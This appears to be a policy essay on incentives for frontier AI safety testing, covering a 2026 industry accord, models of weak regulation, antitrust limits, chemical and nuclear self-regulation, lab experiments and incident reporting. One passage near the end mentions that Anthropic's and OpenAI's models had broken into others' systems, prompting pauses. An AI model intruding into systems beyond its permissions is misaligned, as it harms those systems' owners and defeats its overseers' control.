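The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. In the earlier example, a company saves $6 million by not testing, so a promise without penalties changes its decision only if the embarrassment of breaking it would cost the company more than $6 million. This is quite possible for a famous company if the broken promise becomes public.

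Officials and the six companies have since agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies said in early December that by the end of 2026 they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim for a first compliance review by a board committee by the same date.

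Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists several people who attended the White House meeting but did not sign: Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. A company may not have signed because it dislikes the terms, was not asked, or thinks the Accord concerns other kinds of business. It is also unclear who ought to sign, since far more companies deploy frontier models than train them, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

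A company can sign the Accord without opposing mandates. Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The Accord says it may make sense "over time" to turn the four layers into law.

### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

Some rules may be worse than none. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies that work in sequence. A developer builds a general-purpose model and brings its safety up to a level *β*₀. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and raises its safety to *β*₁. They share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety, and the developer's share is *δ*. In the simplest version their profits are

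developer: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

specialist: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

where *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the cost of each company's effort. Because that cost rises with the square of the effort, it is cheaper for two companies to do half the work each than for one to do it all.

Suppose that *r* and both costs equal 1 and that the companies split the revenue equally. With no regulation, each contributes 0.25, so the final product has a safety level of 0.5, and each earns about 0.19.

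Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49 and requires nothing of the developer. The developer can stop working on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 by itself or sell nothing. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's drops almost to zero.

With these figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A minimum just above 0.375 does the most harm, reducing safety by about a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 can't backfire.

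Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire however the revenue is divided, as long as both companies get a share. They assume that both companies would work on safety without regulation, that the rule binds only the specialist, and that it demands slightly less safety than the two would have achieved anyway.

A testing requirement for frontier developers doesn't meet these conditions, because it falls on the company that moves first. The result is a warning against regulating only the businesses that use those developers' models. In a simulation with one developer and three specialists, regulating only the specialists made two of the three products less safe, while regulating only the developer made all three slightly safer.

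Rules that cover both the developer and the specialist can leave everyone better off. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.19. The companies could not achieve this through promises alone, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

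### What market pressure can and cannot do

In a newer model, weak rules don't backfire. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice. Both the provider and the businesses can pay for extra safety training.

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. This supports the claim that companies have their own reasons to make their products safe.

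The provider may spend too little. Its training makes every agency's chatbot safer, but it has to bargain with each agency over the price of access and so collects only part of the gain. The agencies would be willing, as a group, to pay for more training, but each negotiates alone. If they pay a flat subscription and also do some training themselves, the provider's investment, as a share of the amount that would be best for the industry's profits, is about

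*φ*^(1/(1 − *ρ*)).

Here *φ* is the provider's bargaining power and *ρ* measures how well its training carries over to the agencies' tasks. Both lie between 0 and 1. If both are one-half, the provider does only a quarter of the training that would serve the industry best.

In this model, a minimum standard never lowers total investment in safety, whether it applies to the provider or to the agencies. However, a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market or put the agencies off using AI. Laufer and colleagues reach a different result, which Tsoy attributes to their simpler treatment of costs and their omission of competition and detailed bargaining among the companies. Neither paper measures a real market, so it is uncertain how often weak rules would backfire in practice.

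Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. Pressure from customers makes the agencies in his model careful, but that pressure is weakest for catastrophic risks, which he leaves out.

### Letting rivals do the testing

Competitors sometimes have a reason to test one another's products. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* models firms that check rivals' products for violations of a safety or environmental standard so that the regulator will block their sale. If the regulator also tests products, firms test less and may make less effort to comply. The regulator can do better by testing only to verify competitors' evidence.

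That arrangement works best in large or concentrated markets where firms have strong brands and high quality, and for standards that consumers value highly. The frontier AI market is concentrated and has famous brands, but it is more doubtful that customers value tests for catastrophic risk.

In the model, rivals don't find it worthwhile to test a firm with a poor product, so the firm doesn't comply unless its own customers care a great deal. Relying on rivals to enforce the standard therefore encourages more such firms to enter the market. An obscure developer with a dangerous AI model would escape testing in the same way, even though liability deters such companies least. The regulator could remove a quality label instead of banning the product. That solves the problem of careless entrants but may lead established firms to make less effort.

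Elon Musk, who signed the Accord for xAI, described it as companies "grading each other's homework" (The Korea Times, *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate*, 2026). But the competitors in the model test because a regulator will block a product that fails, and the Accord gives nobody that power. The finding therefore bears on how to enforce a compulsory standard and offers little support for having no standard.

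### Contracts, clubs and compulsory membership

Several schemes fall between a government testing law and a company's unenforced promise to test. They use less compulsion than a law or apply it at a different point, and they differ in what they can withhold from a company that stays out.

| Scheme | What a non-participant still gets free | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance contract | The lower shared risk, if the contract takes effect without it | Nothing, unless every firm has to sign, in which case refusing costs it the whole benefit |
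| Club | The lower shared risk and a share of the industry's good name | Whatever the club reserves, such as a library of attacks or protection from lawsuits |
| Self-regulatory body with compulsory membership | The lower shared risk, if it is exempt or abroad | Its right to operate if the law covers it, and otherwise only a say in the rules |
| Compulsory insurance | The lower shared risk, if it is exempt or abroad | Its right to operate if the law covers it, and otherwise the cover and the insurer's advice |

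**An assurance contract** binds nobody until enough firms have signed. Suppose the five firms in the earlier example draw up a contract to test that takes effect only if all five sign. Once it does, a signatory that doesn't test owes more than $6 million in damages. Signing is safe because the signatories owe nothing if any firm refuses, and if all five sign, each gets 10 instead of 0. The economist Alex Tabarrok has proposed paying the signatories a bonus if too few firms sign, so that signing is better than refusing whether or not the others sign.

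Courts would enforce a contract, unlike a bare agreement, but a firm might still refuse to sign. If the fifth firm refuses, the other four can each gain 6 by signing a new contract among themselves, and the fifth then gets 16, so it will refuse if it expects them to do this. To get it to sign, the four would have to convince it that they would never sign a contract without it. This difficulty doesn't arise in a weakest-link problem, because four firms that test without the fifth each lose 10 and would have no reason to go ahead.

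**A club** has to offer members something worth more than the $6 million a firm saves by not testing. A shared library of attacks might be worth that much, but keeping it from outsiders leaves their models easier to misuse, which endangers the public. Protection from lawsuits avoids this problem. Under SB 813, a California bill that Thomas describes, a state commission would license private organisations to verify AI companies, and companies that passed would receive liability benefits. In a related proposal, members of a certified private body would all lose their protection if one member's lapse led the government to decertify the body. Members would therefore have a reason to watch each other, though Thomas thinks this pressure would be weak in a body with few members.

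Protection from lawsuits appeals least to companies with few assets. An untested model with a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe exposes a company with $200 million in assets to at most $4 million a year in expected damages. Even a complete shield would be worth less to that company than the $6 million it saves by staying out of the scheme. The shield might also reduce the compensation available to victims of a tested model.

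**A self-regulatory body with compulsory membership** already governs American stockbrokers. Every brokerage firm must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which has more than 3,000 members and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, and members can appeal FINRA's decisions to the SEC and then to the courts.

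Thomas would copy this for AI. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every AI company above certain size thresholds to join an industry body. The agency would give that role to the Frontier Model Forum. Thomas writes that every major frontier laboratory except xAI already belongs to it. A board of company representatives and independent directors would write the rules. Large changes to the rules would need the agency's approval after public comment. Small ones, such as an updated test, could take effect immediately, though the agency could suspend them. If a model scored above a set level on a test for biological risk, its developer would have to submit further results before release. A company that released the model without submitting them could face fines or have the model suspended.

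Thomas's scheme deals well with the fear that a statute will fix the wrong tests in place, but it does less about the fear that incumbents will write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for AI, and about a dozen companies would sit on Thomas's board. Thomas relies on independent directors, public comment and the agency to restrain them, and argues that a dozen firms are easier to watch than 3,000. Covered firms could not leave, so the scheme is a mandate, although the industry would draft its details.

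**Compulsory insurance** would make private insurers do some of the regulator's work. An insured company has less reason to be careful, because somebody else will pay for an accident. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer more than offsets this effect. The insurer can charge riskier companies more, make them pay part of any loss, inspect them, refuse cover to those that ignore a safety code, and fund safety research. He favours requiring insurance for catastrophic risks but not routine ones. He also wants the law to encourage the major developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and to forbid a company to rely on an insurer that it alone owns, because the company would still bear the risk.

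In a mutual, each developer helps pay for the others' accidents, so it has a reason to ask whether they test. The four companies in the earlier example can press the fifth to test by raising its premium or refusing to insure it, and without insurance it can't lawfully operate.

Thomas doubts that insurers could carry the risk. American nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, and the government covers losses above the private tier. A policy of that size could still change the fifth company's decision. If testing cuts the chance of a full payout from 2 to 0.5 per cent, a fair premium falls from $10 million to $2.5 million. The company would save $7.5 million on top of the $4 million it gains from its own testing, for a total of $11.5 million against a cost of $10 million. But an insurer can offer that discount only if it can tell a well-tested model from a badly tested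 one. And after a $10 billion catastrophe, $9.5 billion of the loss would still fall on somebody else. Thomas adds that insurers have lately reduced cybersecurity losses mainly by getting companies to adopt long-established precautions, which suggests that they are better at stopping the worst practices than at finding the best ones.

### Antitrust limits on cooperation

Assurance contracts, clubs and the Accord's regular meetings all involve agreements among competitors, which can violate American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some outright, such as price-fixing, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

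A company that tests its own model and delays the release has made no agreement with competitors, so it doesn't run this antitrust risk. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that developers could do much more together, from attacking one another's models to sharing incident reports. An agreement to stop development when a model proves dangerous is a harder case, because a court might see it as a plan to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives the same warning about agreements to slow development.

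Existing antitrust protections cover only some cooperation on AI safety. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act puts qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges about cyber threats, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers other AI dangers. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust enforcement may have been the reason, but offers no evidence from either company.

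In September 2026, as part of a call to slow AI development, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Ferguson said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, did not think his company needed a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. The companies may have asked for more in private than Amodei did in public. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that they approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

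Other officials think current law already allows legitimate collaboration. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, who said that AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. That is true of a firm that would test anyway, but it leaves out firms that hold back because their rivals do. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has invited laboratories to bring him specific concerns, and the department has reportedly considered new guidance. Guidance would help companies predict when the agencies are likely to sue, but it would not stop private plaintiffs. Crowell & Moring notes that some have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

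For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, and many wanted guidance. One raised a problem that guidance may not solve. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected the public from unsafe buildings. Developers who agreed to hold back dangerous models might likewise be unable to defend the agreement on the ground that it prevented a catastrophe, because courts applying the rule of reason count only benefits to competition in an agreement's favor.

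Antitrust law therefore leaves room for companies to develop tests together but makes it risky for them to agree on what to do when a model fails. A law requiring every developer to test and act on the results would avoid this problem, because a company that obeys it has made no agreement with its rivals. Another expert on the Chamber's panel preferred regulation in advance to any exemption, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to keep their models safe.

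## How voluntary and compulsory schemes have performed

Economists have often recreated the five companies' dilemma in the laboratory, with students in place of companies and a few dollars in place of a testing budget. The experimenter decides who faces penalties, so a difference in behaviour can't be explained just by who chose to face them. Studies of the chemical, nuclear and medical industries cover real companies, but the firms that join a scheme may differ from those that stay out.

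### Contributions with and without penalties

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put 112 students into groups of four. In every round, each student received 20 tokens and could keep them or contribute them to a common project. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained. The five companies face the same rate of return, since each gets back $4 million of the $10 million it spends on testing.

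Every student played ten rounds without penalties and ten with them. In the penalty rounds, group members saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each penalty point cost the punisher one token and cut the target's earnings for that round by a tenth.

| Average contribution (out of 20 tokens) | No penalties, all rounds | No penalties, last round | Penalties, all rounds | Penalties, last round |
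|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups every round (72 students) | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same groups throughout (40 students) | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Among students whose groups stayed together, 53 per cent contributed nothing in the last round without penalties, and 82.5 per cent contributed everything they had in the last round with penalties. Some sessions began with penalties and others ended with them. In both, contributions rose or fell as soon as the rule changed, so the penalties caused the difference.

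In the first round, groups with penalties earned about 40 per cent less than groups without, because members contributed little and punished one another a great deal. Groups that kept the same members were better off with penalties from the fourth round and finished about 20 per cent ahead. Groups whose members changed every round were not better off until the ninth. The penalties would have appeared to do more harm than good if they had been judged after three rounds.

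Without penalties, contributions fall even though few people are wholly selfish. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute a little less than them. If developers behave like this, voluntary testing could decline even if none of them intends to abandon it.

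The frontier AI industry is fairly similar to a group of four that meets repeatedly. But the students could see exactly what everyone had contributed, could not leave, and punished one another themselves. AI companies have few lawful ways to fine one another, and a government has to find out what they did before it can punish them.

### Choosing a group with penalties

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let 84 students choose whether to be subject to penalties. The students played 30 rounds in seven groups of twelve. At the start of each round, every student joined one of two communities, only one of which allowed members to punish or reward each other. Each community multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and divided the result among those members alone.

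In one experiment, 84 students chose between a community with penalties and one without. Most avoided the penalties at first, but by the last round 93 per cent had chosen them, according to *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023). These students contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while those in the other community contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9. The original study's abstract, quoted by Giberson (2006), calls the community without penalties "fully depopulated", although six students were still in it at the end.

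Early on, the community with penalties may have attracted the students who were most willing to cooperate. That can't explain much of the final result, because by then nearly all the students were in that community.

Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. Five laboratories met all the criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64 per cent chose penalties in the last round, and they earned barely more than those who did not. In Warsaw, 83 per cent chose them, but they earned so little extra that the difference could have been due to chance.

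The result is encouraging for clubs such as a shared library of attacks, where members can keep outsiders from benefiting. It is less informative about the risk of catastrophe, because a developer that refuses to test still benefits when its rivals do, while a student who chose the community without penalties got nothing from the other one. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006) noted this limitation in the working paper for their own experiment: earlier studies either shut free riders out of the benefit or applied the rule to everyone.

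### Staying outside and still benefiting

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, gave outsiders that benefit. Their experiment is the closest of the three to the choice that AI developers face. Groups of four students stayed together for 20 rounds, and each round had three stages:

1. Each student said whether he or she was willing to join an organisation whose members had to contribute all 20 of their tokens.
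2. The willing students learned how many of them there were and voted. The organisation formed only if all of them agreed, and its members then shared a cost of two tokens.
3. Members contributed everything automatically. Outsiders contributed as much or as little as they liked, and all four students shared the proceeds.

Each token returned 0.4 to every student in one version and 0.65 in another, with 44 players in each version. Another 76 students played the same games but could not form an organisation.

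If outsiders contribute nothing, each member earns 20*as* − 2/*s*, where *a* is the return and *s* is the number of members. A student in a group where nobody contributes earns 20, so an organisation needs at least three members to be worth joining when the return is 0.4, and at least two when it is 0.65. If students act out of self-interest, an organisation of exactly the minimum size should form and the remaining students should free-ride. Barrett makes a similar prediction for treaties, and the three-firm testing agreement in the earlier example uses the same reasoning.

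| Return | Students willing to join | Each member would earn | Each outsider would earn | Organisation formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 15 | 36 | 1 time in 34 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 15 times in 65 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 31.5 | – | 79 times in 114 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 25 | 46 | 15 times in 40 |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59 | 22 times in 59 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | – | 90 times in 99 |

The students usually refused to form the organisation if anyone stayed out. With the lower return, three willing students could have earned 23.3 each instead of 20, but they turned the organisation down 50 times out of 65. When all four were willing, they usually accepted it, and in the last five rounds they did so 94 per cent of the time. About three-quarters of the organisations that formed included all four students.

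Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of unequal results. In the theory they use, a person's satisfaction is his earnings minus *α* times the average amount by which the others are ahead of him. In a three-member organisation with the lower return, the outsider is 20.7 tokens ahead of each member and the members are level with one another, so the average is 6.9. The organisation raises a member's earnings by 3.3 tokens, so he will reject it if *α* is greater than about 0.48. With the higher return he would gain much more by accepting, so he would refuse only if he disliked inequality far more strongly. Students did accept more often in that version.

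Two features of the experiment make the students look more averse to free riders than they may have been. A single member could veto the organisation, so if the votes were independent, a 23 per cent success rate for three members means that each voted yes about 61 per cent of the time. Some of the refusals were also probably self-interested, because students still contributed a little when no organisation formed and so lost less by refusing than the theory assumes. With the lower return they contributed 4.2 tokens on average and earned about 22.5 each, less than one token short of what a three-member organisation offered. With the higher return they contributed 8.5 and earned about 33.6, so a two-member organisation that paid 25 would have left them worse off.

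Being able to form an organisation still helped. With the lower return, average contributions rose from 5.0 tokens to 10.6. With the higher return, they rose from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that could be due to chance. These comparisons include the groups that tried to organise and failed, as well as everyone else who had the option, so they don't depend on who chose to join.

For AI, the experiment suggests that developers might support a rule that binds all of them but reject one that exempts a rival, even if the narrower rule would benefit them. An exemption could therefore reduce support for a testing law among the firms it covers. A legislature can act without those firms' unanimous consent, but governments negotiating an agreement need one another's consent. Kosfeld and colleagues recall that when the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001, Australia's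 environment minister doubted that the protocol could succeed without the Americans.

A company's board may be less troubled by unfairness than a student is, and may accept a profitable agreement that also enriches a competitor. Partial agreements would then be easier to reach than they were in the laboratory. They might also be harder to keep, since the students' computers carried out their promises automatically. In a further test with 52 students, members faced penalties instead, and they learned more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same. The experiment doesn't show how a mandate would have compared, because nobody in it could force an outsider to contribute.

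### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried a voluntary scheme on a large scale. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people polled didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes containing more than 100 management practices that its members had to adopt. The association's roughly 180 members accounted for most of the industry's output.

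Companies could share in the better reputation without joining. Nash, who studied such codes, observes that nonmembers get many of a trade association's benefits, and that associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public distrusts.

The codes specified what companies had to do but not what they had to achieve. A company had to reduce its waste, for example, but chose its own target. It assessed its own progress every year, and nobody outside had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

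King and Lenox saw two ways in which such a scheme could fail. Heavy polluters might join to benefit from the other members' reputation, and any company might adopt the codes on paper and then do nothing. Members were generally larger and polluted more to begin with than chemical companies outside the association, so King and Lenox compared how quickly the two groups improved on toxic emissions. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994) had already identified collective-action problems with the programme in Australia.

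Lenox told Duke's student newspaper that the whole industry was getting cleaner over these years, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). Responsible Care would therefore have looked like a success if its members had not been compared with firms outside it.

Later research is more mixed. In 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with statistically similar plants whose owners had not joined, and found that membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent. But in a separate study that year, they found that membership cut the frequency of accidents by roughly two-thirds. Both studies tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join, though no statistical method does this as reliably as an experiment.

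An explosion destroys a company's own plant and makes the news, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours and gets little attention. That may be why the same voluntary programme worked for explosions and failed for emissions. If so, AI developers will probably work hard to prevent failures that would embarrass them or disable their own systems, and less hard to prevent harm to other people that would be difficult to trace back to them. A catastrophe would get attention, but a company can go for years without one and so without learning that its precautions were inadequate.

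By 2002 the association had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King, citing a federal report, gives his research with Lenox some of the credit for these changes. He also writes that effective schemes tend to face pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and to have impartial checks on compliance and a forum for changing the rules. The White House Accord provides for outside auditors and regular meetings, but because the administration opposes heavier regulation, the companies have less to fear if the accord fails.

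### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators went much further after the Three Mile Island accident. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends inspectors, some of them borrowed from other operators, to every plant in the country. INPO grades each plant and tells chief executives how their plants compare with others. It has no legal power to punish anybody.

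The operators' mutual insurer and the federal regulator supply that power. The insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO and takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. Trout proposes that a mutual do much the same for AI. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An operator that left INPO would not break the law, but it would have trouble insuring its reactor and could expect close attention from the NRC.

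American nuclear plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after INPO was founded. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period. The operators had also just seen one of their peers lose a reactor, which might have made them more careful even without INPO.

INPO is thus better evidence for industry-run inspection backed by the state than for voluntary testing. Like the nuclear operators, AI developers are few and share a reputation. But they don't need a federal licence to run a model or insurance to sell one, so a similar institute for AI would have little to threaten them with. They also compete much more directly than nuclear operators did in 1979, when most American electricity companies were local monopolies with little to lose by sharing what they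 knew.

### What compulsory tests have done for drugs and medical devices

Drug companies have to test their products before they can sell them, and patients sometimes die while they wait for a drug to be tested. Moderna developed its Covid-19 vaccine in about two weeks and then spent most of a year on clinical trials. A fair assessment of a testing law has to weigh these delays against the harm the tests prevent.

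In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues compared the benefits and harms of laws that let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Approvals became faster, and the economists estimated that earlier access to new drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the possible loss at no more than about 56,000 years, based on drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Slow review can therefore do more harm than faster review, even where the products are dangerous. But companies still had to run the same kinds of trials, and only the official review was quicker, so the finding supports having well-staffed regulators more than it supports removing tests.

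Parker Rogers (2023) studied medical devices that the FDA had moved into categories with lighter requirements. More companies entered the markets for these devices, and they introduced more and better products, than in markets for devices whose rules had stayed the same. Deaths and serious injuries from defective devices did not measurably increase, and for some devices they fell. Rogers suggests that companies took more care because the change exposed them to more lawsuits.

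This is the best evidence here against compulsory testing, and because he compares similar products under different rules, differences in the type of company can't easily explain the result. The evidence applies least to AI catastrophes. The FDA relaxed the rules for devices it had years of experience with and presumably thought fairly safe. Lawsuits can replace tests only if the maker can pay for the damage, and after a catastrophe it often couldn't.

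Evidence on the other side comes from coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open heart patients' arteries. The United States required much more testing than Europe before companies could sell new stents. Matthew Grennan and Robert Town compared the two markets in 2020, weighing what doctors learned from the tests against what patients lost by waiting. They could not distinguish the American rules from the best possible ones, and found that Europe would have gained from more testing.

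*Regulating New Product Testing*, a 2024 draft paper by Collard-Wexler, Grennan and Steck, uses these data to model companies that develop stents, decide how much to test them and compete for sales. It simulates several rules and compares each with an ideal regulator who could choose the right amount of testing for every product.

| Rule | Benefit to society, as a share of the ideal | Spending on tests | Average number of new products on sale |
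|---|---|---|---|
| No compulsory tests | 63% | $1.3 million | 0.26 |
| At least 12 rounds of tests | 93% | $3.4 million | 0.21 |
| At least 15 rounds of tests | 72% | $1.9 million | 0.15 |

Without a rule, the most promising products still got plenty of testing (about eight rounds for one in the top tenth), but products of middling promise got almost none. Compulsory testing therefore mattered most for middling products. It also kept some poor products off the market, which left room for better ones to enter later. Requiring twelve rounds reduced the number of products on sale by a fifth, but the gain was still large.

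A regulator would require fifteen rounds of testing if it assumed that companies never test voluntarily and never abandon a product because of the cost. The three extra rounds eliminate about two-thirds of the gain from having a rule. Spending on tests also falls because so many companies abandon their products. A legislature that doesn't know the right amount of testing for an AI model could easily make an error of that size.

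Collard-Wexler and colleagues also simulated a rule that lets a product be sold only if it seems good enough after testing. It achieved about 78 per cent of the ideal, less than the 12-round minimum, because it required the fewest tests of the most promising products, which are the ones most worth testing. Guerreiro and colleagues recommended official approval for AI. The two results are compatible because the harms differ. Heart specialists choose stents for their patients and can read the test results, so good information does much to protect them. When an AI model endangers people who never chose it, publishing the test results may not stop its release.

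The model counts only the value of stents to patients and manufacturers, so it leaves out the strongest reason for testing AI, which is the danger to third parties. It also assumes that each round of tests reveals something true about the product, which is more likely to hold for stents than for AI. The figures come from a simulation, so they don't count injuries that real tests prevented.

### What AI companies have done with their promises

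AI companies have made public safety promises since at least July 2023, when seven of them agreed with the White House on voluntary commitments that included internal and external testing before release. Nine more companies had signed by the following summer.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on how well their public record matched the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the files someone would need to steal a model, and eleven scored zero. The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would also get zero. Companies have good reason to keep some security details private, so this commitment is the hardest to judge from outside.

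The scores lack a comparison with companies that didn't sign, so a high score may mean either that the promise changed what a company did or that the company promised what it was already going to do. Low scores are more informative, since they show that a company can sign, disclose almost nothing and suffer no obvious penalty.

Later promises have been more detailed. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Many did, but most of the changes Zhu traced in later versions weakened the frameworks.

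The most important such change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It cited pressure from competitors, which is what Askell and colleagues' account of a race would predict. Anthropic had argued for strict safety rules more publicly than most of its rivals, so the kind of company that made the pledge can't explain why the pledge failed. But a company has an obvious motive to blame its competitors for a decision that also suits its own business, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done if the others had made the same pledge.

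A few months later, in the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work after incidents involving their own models, though no law required them to. These pauses are hard to reconcile with the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, especially Anthropic's, because the company had already given up its formal promise to pause.

The circumstances were unusually favourable to restraint, however. A company whose models have just broken into others' systems has reason to fear lawsuits, investigations and another incident, so stopping protects the company as well as everyone else. In the five-firm example, it is as if the private value of testing had risen above its cost. Both companies were also among the leaders and could withstand the delay better than a rival struggling to catch up. Their conduct is good evidence that large developers will act alone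 once something has visibly gone wrong with their own models. Safety testing, though, is meant to find the fault earlier, when the danger is still uncertain and a competitor may be about to release.

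## What a developer gains by not reporting incidents

A developer that pays for a test gets a better model when the test finds a fault, but it gets very little from reporting an incident, because it can repair its own model without telling anyone. Reporting an incident also warns rivals about a fault they may share, embarrasses the developer, and may give evidence to people who want to sue it. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, call this "a classic collective action problem", made worse when a developer can't trust its competitors to be equally frank.

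An unreported incident is also harder to detect than a skipped test, because a regulator can ask every developer for its test results but can't ask about an incident it has never heard of. But the benefits of reporting are easier to withhold from companies that don't take part. Developers can refuse to share their incident reports with a company that never files any, whereas a company that refuses to test still benefits from the lower risk of catastrophe when others do.

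### Five firms with one incident each

Suppose each of the five firms has one incident this year. Reporting it costs the firm $3 million in embarrassment and legal exposure, and the lesson is worth $2 million to each of the other four. (These figures are invented and unrelated to the earlier costs of testing.) If all five report, each gains $8 million from the others' lessons and loses $3 million by reporting its own incident, for a net gain of $5 million. If nobody reports, each gets nothing.

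When anyone may read the reports, a firm that stays silent while the others report gets a payoff of 8. Reporting leaves a firm 3 worse off whatever the others do, so nobody reports, just as nobody tested in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. When only firms that report may read the reports, a firm that alone stays silent gets 0 and would gain 5 by reporting.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues propose this second arrangement in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). Under their principle of reciprocity, only developers that contribute information receive any from the others. These developers share information about risks, harms and remedies with one another and with outside experts, but give commercially sensitive details of how they built a model only to the government.

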